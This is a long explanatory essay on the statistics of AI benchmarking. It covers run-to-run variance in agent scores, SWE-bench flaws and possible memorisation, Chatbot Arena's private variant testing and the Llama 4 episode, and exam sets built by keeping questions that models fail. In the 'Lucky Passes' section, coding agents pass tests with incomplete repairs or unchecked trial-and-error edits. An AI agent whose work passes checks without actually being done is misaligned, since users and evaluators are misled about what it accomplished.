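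An early agent built on GPT-4 scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in six runs on 300 tasks of the same kind, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which suggested that reruns were hardly necessary. But the agent solved different tasks in different runs, and 32.7% of the tasks were solved at least once. The overall score stayed stable because successes gained and lost between runs mostly cancelled out.

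The differences between attempts probably cancelled out this closely by luck. The attempt variance, which is p(1 − p) averaged over tasks, equals pass@2 minus pass@1. For the GPT-4 agent, this was 23.9% − 17.9%, or 6.0%. Independent attempts on 300 tasks should have produced a standard deviation of √(0.06/300), or 1.4 points, in the score. Six runs would agree as closely as these did only about 2% of the time.

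A stronger objection is that here, as with the AIME, reruns do nothing about the choice of tasks. In June 2026 Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this matters for 16 models on 99 short programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. If a is the attempt variance and q the variance between questions, unlimited reruns can narrow the confidence interval for a model's success rate on new problems by at most

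1 − 1/√(1 + a/q)

This was 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain was small because the models either always passed or always failed about 80% of the problems. Of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking, 12 still could not be distinguished by the usual 95% standard.

The models in that study wrote one answer per problem at a temperature of 0.3, so agents may have more to gain. Applying the formula to the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues published gives a limit of about 29% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and 14% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. These limits apply only to claims about tasks outside the test, so they don't affect the power calculation above.

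Zhou and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget between new tasks and reruns. The best number of runs per task is

√((a / q) × (cost of a new task / cost of one attempt))

For DeepSWE-preview, a and q are about equal. If writing and checking a new task cost as much as 25 attempts, five runs per task would be the best use of the money. If it cost as much as four attempts, two runs would be enough.

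### Passes that agents reached by luck

An agent can also work poorly and still pass, which its score doesn't show. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, May 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It compared each run's steps with those of other runs that had passed the same task, and scored how complete and orderly the work was. It called the 10.7% of runs that scored below a fixed cutoff "Lucky Passes". In some of these runs the agent had repeated similar edits until one worked, and in others it had never checked its repair.

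The share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those passes fell below the cutoff.

"Lucky" is a slightly misleading name, because the score measures how an agent worked, not how likely it is to pass again. An agent that works by trial and error might pass every time. Sahoo and colleagues also count 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid but unusual approaches, so "lucky" hardly describes those.

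The 41 runs in which the agent made only part of the repair and the tests didn't catch it are more worrying. They make up 3.6% of all the passes, which is larger than the leads that decide many comparisons. Better tests would help where reruns don't, since an agent that makes the same partial repair ten times will pass ten times.

### The strongest agents of late 2026

The same cause of spread applies to stronger agents, because they also sample tokens randomly and build each step on the previous ones. Claude Opus 5's results on the simulated office tasks described earlier also varied from run to run.

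The exact numbers don't carry over to other agents and tests. The spread depends on how many tasks an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and a very strong agent has few of those left on an old test. At a score of 95%, the standard deviation between runs on 500 tasks can't exceed 1.0 point. On other tests, the spread can differ between strong models. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents build and update 32 web applications, found a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs for Claude Fable 5, but about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose grades were only 0.001 apart. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports standard deviations of 4.5 to 20.8 points for one unchanged agent measured four or five times on each of five benchmarks, far larger than any in the 60,000 attempts. Commercial harnesses often summarise an agent's earlier steps to save space, and Bjarnason and colleagues did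 not test how that affects the spread.

Some developers still publish scores on SWE-bench Verified, and at least one now averages several runs. Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 report on its new models lists five-run averages of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The 6.4-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is at least eight standard errors, so luck in the attempts can't explain it, but the half-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could easily be luck. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because, as Digital Applied (2026) points out, Anthropic took its competitors' figures from the competitors' own reports. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish such figures with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling.

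OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark in February 2026. It had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. An agent that solved only the other 418 tasks would score 83.6%. To reach 95.0%, Fable 5 must have passed an average of at least 57 flawed tasks per run. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, the reviewers may have been too strict, or it may have remembered the tasks. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or the original fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to withdraw, since a leaked test can make rivals look better, but the flaws are real whatever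 its motive.

OpenAI first recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

SWE-bench Verified can still separate weaker agents, but it is a poor way to rank the best ones. Newer tests are designed to include repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal, requires at least five attempts per task for its public ranking, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on private company code, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Its 640 runs work out to eight attempts at each of ten tasks by each of eight setups. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, or 31 successes in 80 attempts. Making eight attempts per task removes much of the luck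 between runs, but with only ten tasks, choosing different ones could easily change the ranking.

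## Private testing on Chatbot Arena and the choice of the best variant

Running a test many times makes a score steadier, but the score is trustworthy only if the developer would have published it whatever the result. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) is a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. It let companies test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of just one.

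### How votes become ratings

A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a model's reputation therefore can't influence the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask people to compare answers because so many different voters would not grade them on one consistent scale.

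The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system that Willison used for his pelicans, and then switched to the Bradley-Terry model. This assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 15 points means winning 52% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. Software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through their ratings if they faced some of the same opponents.

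When two models are about equal, each vote is as uncertain as a coin flip, and one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. After n votes, the standard error of a rating is therefore roughly

347 / √n

This comes to 10 points after 1,200 votes and 1.3 points after 75,000. A September 2026 leaderboard snapshot in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) fits the formula fairly well. Claude Fable 5.1 had a confidence interval of ±11 points from 2,906 votes, where the formula gives ±13. Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of ±3 from 76,015 votes, where the formula gives ±2.5.

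The top ten models in that snapshot were within 15 points of one another. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. For Fable 5.1, in third place, the range would run from first to at least 11th.

### Llama 4 in second place and in 32nd

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its launch announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it had been tuned by Meta for conversation and was not the model that people could download.

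Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Chatbot Arena had no specific rule against testing customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

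LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

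The problem was that Meta used the experimental version's rating of 1417, which may well have been accurate, to advertise a different model.

### Twenty-seven variants from one company

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported how extensively companies had been testing models privately. They collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its maker.

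The site gave companies the ratings of their private variants but did not require them to publish those ratings. A company could therefore test many variants, release the one with the highest rating and never mention the rest.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. Their ties to Cohere give them an interest in the outcome, but LMArena has one too, and much of the dispute is about arithmetic that anyone can check.

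### Why the best of ten looks 15 points too good

Suppose a company tests ten variants that all have a true rating of 1400, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant's measured rating will typically be about 1415. If the company publishes only that rating, the model will look about 15 points better than it is, even though every vote was fair. In the September 2026 snapshot, first and tenth place were 15 points apart.

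The composition bet also counted the best of ten pictures, but its rules stated in advance that there would be ten tries. A reader who sees only the 1415 rating doesn't know there were nine others.

More votes reduce the error. The table shows how many points luck adds, on average, to the best of several equally good variants.

| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
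|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | +6 | +17 | +25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | +4 | +10 | +14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| 75,000 | 1.3 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a gain of around 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. Ties probably explain some of the difference, since they make votes less variable than coin flips.

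Real variants usually differ in quality, and then picking the highest rating also tends to pick a better model. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of their own, and each measured rating still has a standard error of 10 points:

| Standard deviation of true ratings | How much better the winner looks than the average variant | How much better it is | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
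| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 40 | 63 | 60 | 4 |

When the variants differ more, choosing the best one yields a larger gain, and a smaller share of that gain comes from luck. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* distinguishes real gains from lucky ones and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

This applies to Llama 4 as well. Even if Meta had picked the best of 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, luck would have added only about 13 points. The experimental version's distinctive style probably mattered more.

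### A simulation and two real tests

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulating a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. Testing 20 of them raised the expected best rating by about 50 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they summarize the gain as about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with that result. LMArena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, which determined the result. The paper now describes simulated contests and Bradley-Terry ratings, but the result still depends heavily on the assumed differences between variants.

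If ratings follow a bell curve, gaining 50 points by choosing the best of 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so nearly all of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that luck alone can inflate a rating by 50 points.

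The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

Both sides are right about this test. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time through noise alone. But a company that publishes the higher of two such ratings exploits that noise, and would overstate its model's rating by about 6 points on average.

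In a second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Equally good versions would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so at least part of the gap was probably real. But Singh and colleagues call the two scores the "extreme ends" of those they obtained. If they chose the pair from a larger set of results, this gap would be less surprising.

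### Who gets the prompts

Private testing also gives companies data. When a model answers on the site through its developer's own servers, the developer receives the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests. The highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

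LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and said their share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models and excluded models such as Llama, which release their weights but not everything else. In the current paper, the two groups together have 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure.

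The prompts are useful because some of them recur. About 7.3% of the prompts in a sample from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much training on such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the Arena data hadn't made the models more knowledgeable.

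LMArena pointed out that a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's rating would rise on the leaderboard, which is based on human votes. Still, ArenaHard's rankings correlate strongly with those of human voters, and training on visitors' prompts very likely gives a model some advantage when those visitors vote.

### Where the two sides still differ

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many variants as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena says that any developer could do it, capacity permitting, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that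 the old policy had not made this clear and that smaller developers may not have known they could.

The two sides also disagree about whether tuning a model to win votes is a problem. The Decoder reports that LMArena called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues regard much of this tuning as overfitting to one website. More votes can't settle the disagreement, because if visitors like long answers with emoticons, a model that writes them will keep its high rating. Whether it deserves that rating depends on what the reader wants from a chatbot.

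### Which controls the site has adopted

The simplest way to remove the effect of luck on the winner's rating is to retest the winner and count only the new votes. Combining the new votes with the old ones removes only part of the effect. Suppose a company picks the highest-rated of ten equally good variants after 3,000 votes each, which inflates the winner's rating by about 10 points. After 2,000 more votes, the combined rating is still about 6 points too high. A rating based on the new votes alone would not have this bias, but its standard error would be about 8 points.

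LMArena's policy of May 2025 partly addressed this. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" tag for any model tested anonymously before release. The new rule covers more models but is vaguer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy of April 2026, requires "enough" fresh votes without specifying a number, and leaves it unclear whether the earlier votes stop counting. In July 2026 the site did recalculate Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

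Another control is to disclose how many variants a company tried. This would warn readers about possible inflation, but they couldn't correct for it exactly without knowing how much the variants really differed. Publishing every rating would solve that. If ten ratings varied no more than their standard errors would explain, readers could conclude that the top variant's lead was probably due to chance. Singh and colleagues asked for all results to be public and for a strict limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time as an example.

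Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the 2026 policy, companies may still test multiple variants. Arena shares the results with them privately and then removes the variants from the site. The changelog up to late October 2026 lists no rule that would put either proposal into effect.

Arena has taken further steps to prevent another Llama 4 episode. A company that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, the company can't stop the test or keep the score secret. Arena also lists the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

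The site's commitment to open data has weakened. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction" of the data. Arena may also have a commercial reason to keep private results private. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. If the customers include companies on the leaderboard, a rule making every result public could cost Arena some of that business.

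## Humanity's First Exam and the filtering of questions by model failure

People who build hard tests often write many questions, try them on current models and keep the ones that the models fail. This guarantees low scores at first, even if some of the questions aren't hard. A model may also fail because the answer key is wrong, or because it happened to slip on that attempt. Keeping questions that models missed by chance selects for bad luck, the reverse of what a company does when it publishes only the best of many ratings.

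### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the 550 best questions.

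Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on four models if it included images, or six if it was text only. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human reviewers.

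When the exam came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the record in February 2026 was still only 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Each model answered each of the 2,158 text-only questions once, so these scores have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the gap between the two models, about 13 questions, could easily be luck.

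### Why the filter collects wrong answer keys

Suppose 5% of the questions people submit have a wrong answer key, and the models fail 20% of the sound ones. If a question's key is wrong, even a correct answer counts as a failure, so nearly all the bad questions pass the filter. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps about 50 bad questions and 190 sound ones, so about 21% of the test is bad. With stronger models that fail only 5% of the sound questions, the filter keeps about 50 bad questions and 48 sound ones, so more than half of the test is bad.

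Human reviewers can remove bad questions afterwards, but checking specialised material is slow. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They later paid for error reports and had experts audit two samples of 200 questions, with the original contributors replying to any criticism. From the second sample, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public questions. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted as disagreement. A disputed answer may still be correct, because sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed.

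A larger review, reported in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found more errors. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use, so the number of revisions overstates the effect on scores.

The effect on scores was still large. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had corrected, and from 33% to 43% on all the text-only questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the ratio of the two gains implies that the team had corrected about 26% of the text-only questions, and that GPT-5.2 got only about 40% of the others right. So the corrected questions were easier for it than the rest, as one would expect if wrong answer keys had let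 fairly easy questions through the filter.

Part of this gain may reflect bias in the new answer keys. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find errors and suggest repairs, which may have pulled the keys towards the answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, but some are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the tokens is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because the computer rounds numbers differently in the two steps. The team changed this to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the rounding differences do occur in practice.

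### An exam of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google used a similar filter to build a test of easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers began by writing "seed" questions. Each seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and require no expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. They tested each seed four times on each of five models, ranging from the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. They ended up with 321 seeds.

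They then wrote four variants of each seed, so that a good result wouldn't depend on one lucky wording. In the family with the neon sign, for example, one variant asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase, and another for the colour of the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure, this time on a panel of seven models. The researchers couldn't produce four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 families of five questions.

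Four people then tried to answer each seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. (ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, also selects tasks by whether people can solve them.) They got 80.3% of their answers right, and the researchers dropped every family whose seed had defeated more than one of the four. An audit and a final trim followed:

| Stage | Families | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete families of five | 315 | 1,575 |
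| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
| The family passed the audit | 136 | 680 |
| Researchers dropped one variant from each family | 136 | 544 |

The audit removed 46% of the families that had passed the human test. Their questions were ambiguous, had wrong answers, changed the task between variants or confused the automatic grader. That is a high share for such simple questions, and it suggests that filtering by model failure selects for faulty questions at this level too. In the human test, the person who graded the solvers' answers had attributed only 4 of the 248 wrong ones to a fault in the question or its key, although the audit also covered the variants and the automatic grader.

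### How much of the filter is luck?

Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail a seed. If every model answers a particular question correctly with probability p, and the tries are independent, the question passes the filter with probability

1 − p²⁰

For p = 97%, this is 46%, so nearly half of the questions that every panel model gets right 97% of the time would count as questions that models fail. The table compares this rule with the one in Humanity's Last Exam for text questions with exact answers, assuming each of the six models there had one try.

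| Each model's success rate on the question | Passes if all six models fail | Passes if any of 20 tries fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 2% | almost 100% |
| 90% | almost 0% | 88% |
| 97% | almost 0% | 46% |
| 99% | almost 0% | 18% |

The older exam's rule mostly rejects questions that models can often solve, while the newer rule lets in many that models rarely get wrong. The newer rule is even looser for variants, because seven models have 28 chances to fail, so a question with a 97% success rate passes the filter 57% of the time. An author who kept writing variants at that level would need only about seven to find four that pass.

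Chance failures lead to regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result tends to be closer to the average. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right and tries each one once. It will fail about 30. The model starts with a score of 0% on a test made of those 30 questions, but if it takes the test again, it will get about 29 right. The same effect probably made the newer GPT-3 look somewhat better than it was on Marcus's questions, which he had picked because older models failed them.

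This happened on a small scale with Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o and o1 were both on its panel and had failed every exact-answer question when it was submitted, yet they scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Some of those points may come from multiple-choice questions, where the filter allowed one model to be right. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores to random variation in the models' output and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

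Probably only a few of the questions in Humanity's First Exam got in because models failed by chance on questions they usually answer correctly. Kelly and colleagues later gave the finished test to four of the five models on the original panel, with six new tries at each question. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%. If these models normally got most of the questions right 97% of the time, their scores would have been close to 97%.

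Testing newer models avoids much of the remaining problem. The main results cover 18 models, 16 of them released after the researchers had finished collecting questions. None of the 18 was on the panels used for the original filter, so the panels' chance failures don't lower these models' scores.

But testing newer models doesn't remove every effect of selection. A wrong answer key penalises a new model as much as an old one, and a new model may share the old ones' weaknesses. The researchers also used output from the tested models in the audit and in choosing which variant to drop. Where no variant in a family had a fault, they usually dropped the one that models passed most often, which selects for failure a second time. Comparisons with the panel models are less fair, because the questions were filtered using those models' particular weaknesses. Some of the 13-point gap between GPT-5.5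 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may come from this.

### One try and sixteen tries

Each of the 18 models answered each question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated pass^4 for each question, which is the chance that a model would get it right on all four of four tries. They then multiplied the estimates for the four questions in a family to get the chance that the model would get all 16 tries right.

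The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries at a question had to be correct. The last column of the table shows what the 16-try score would be if a model had the same chance of success on every question and its errors were independent.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
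| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

A model with a 97% success rate on every question would get all 16 tries right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real models did much better, so their failures are concentrated in particular questions. Suppose a model always fails 16 of the 544 questions (about 3%) and never fails the others. If those 16 are all in different families, the model still gets 120 of the 136 families (88%) completely right, which is close to the average for the top five.

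GPT-6.2 Astra fits this pattern best. On a single question, its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of succeeding all four times was 97.5%, so its results hardly changed from one try to the next. It nearly always got about a dozen questions wrong and had almost no trouble with the rest.

This affects how to read the paper's main measure, the "Family Reliability Gap". The gap is the chance of at least one success in the 16 tries minus the chance of 16 successes. It ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Kelly and colleagues conclude from it that when leading models fail easy tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. But a success on any of the four questions counts as a success for the family. A model that always solves three of the questions and never solves the fourth has a gap of 100 points in that family,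 although its answers never vary.

On average across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the 16-try score came from questions that a model failed in all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes got right. The model may sometimes get some of the first group right too, since six failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 39%.

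The 16-try score also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on 16, which is 4.5 times as much. The uncertainty also grows about threefold, because there are only 136 families and one bad question can spoil a whole family. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Sol's score extends about 5 points either way, so the test can't reliably separate it from Gemini 4 Neon.

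Refusals have the same magnified effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of its tries, but those refusals lowered its 16-try score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Which easy questions defeat the models

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, followed by miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon got 72% when it repeated the work. Some of this share reflects the content of the test, because 58% of the questions include pictures.

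More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from its low reasoning setting to its high one, its 16-try score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the vision seeds and least accurate on those involving mathematics and rules.

The failures seem to depend more on the particular picture or wording than on the type of task. A model that completely lacked a skill such as counting would tend to fail all four questions in a counting family, but failing one question was a weak predictor of failing the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were unrelated within families, its 16-try score would be 77.4%, and its actual score was only about three points higher.

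Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. This can happen because the models share a blind spot or because the answer key is wrong. The researchers had checked this family by hand, and in a separate audit Claude Fable 5.2 judged only 3% of all the wrong answers to be possibly correct or defensible. Still, a single wrong key makes a perfect score on its family impossible and lowers an otherwise reliable model's score by about 0.7 points. Five wrong keys would explain almost half of GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall.

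### Tuning tasks to a target success rate

A test builder can choose a target success rate and adjust the tasks until a model reaches it, instead of collecting questions that models fail. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) automates this for three types of task. In one, a model has to work out where objects end up after a series of moves on a grid. A larger grid or more moves usually makes the task harder.

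The process runs for ten rounds. A "designer" model proposes settings, such as the size of the grid, and a program generates a small set of problems with computed answers. The model under test attempts them, and the designer sees its success rate before proposing new settings. At the end, the method keeps the settings that came closest to the target. The researchers used targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini, and then measured how far the chosen settings missed on a larger set of new problems. With GPT-5 as the designer, the average misses were:

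| Task | Miss during the search | Miss on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on a grid | 0.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Finding a sequence of arithmetic steps | 5.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Airline customer service | 5.3 points | 13.2 points |

The misses grew on new problems because, among ten small samples, the one closest to the target is closest partly by luck. A company's best chatbot variant tends to lose points in a retest for the same reason. The researchers measured this effect by drawing new problems, which is harder with a fixed list of questions. They repeated each experiment only three times, so the averages are rough. The advantage over simpler methods is also uncertain, since a random search that reused its best settings missed by 8.4 points on the grid task.

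A miss of this size matters little when comparing models. The Fisher information formula in the first section peaks at a 50% success rate, and a task 13 points away still provides about 93% of the maximum information. Computing the answers also removes most of the risk of wrong answer keys. The main limitation is that a program must be able to generate and solve the problems, which is difficult for questions about hummingbird anatomy or photographs of mugs.

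### Does a test built from failures exaggerate weakness?

Even the best models fail several percent of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, but this doesn't show that they fail simple tasks that often in general, because the researchers discarded the easy questions that no panel model failed. Suppose the panel had answered nine out of ten candidate questions perfectly and that a newer model would too. If that model fails 3% of the remaining questions, it fails only 0.3% of all the candidates. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they measured reliability on tasks chosen to expose blind spots, not on a fair sample of everyday questions.

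The comparison with people is also weaker than the exam's name suggests. Human solvers got 90.8% of the surviving seeds right, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on one try. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which seeds to keep. They didn't ask anyone to answer a whole family four times, but a person who made independent mistakes at the human solvers' rate would have about a 21% chance of getting all 16 answers right. Many of the human mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter, that a second look would probably have caught.

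The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do, while someone who wants to automate a task needs to know the least they can count on, which the researchers call the "reliability floor". Filtering questions by model failure is an efficient way to look for it. If a model fails 0.3% of easy questions, a random set of 544 would contain only one or two failures, too few to show whether the problem lies in vision, arithmetic or elsewhere. The filtered set contains enough failures to show that it lies mostly in vision. If the answer key is right, a model that miscounts the same mugs in all six tries has a real weakness, regardless of how the researchers found the picture.

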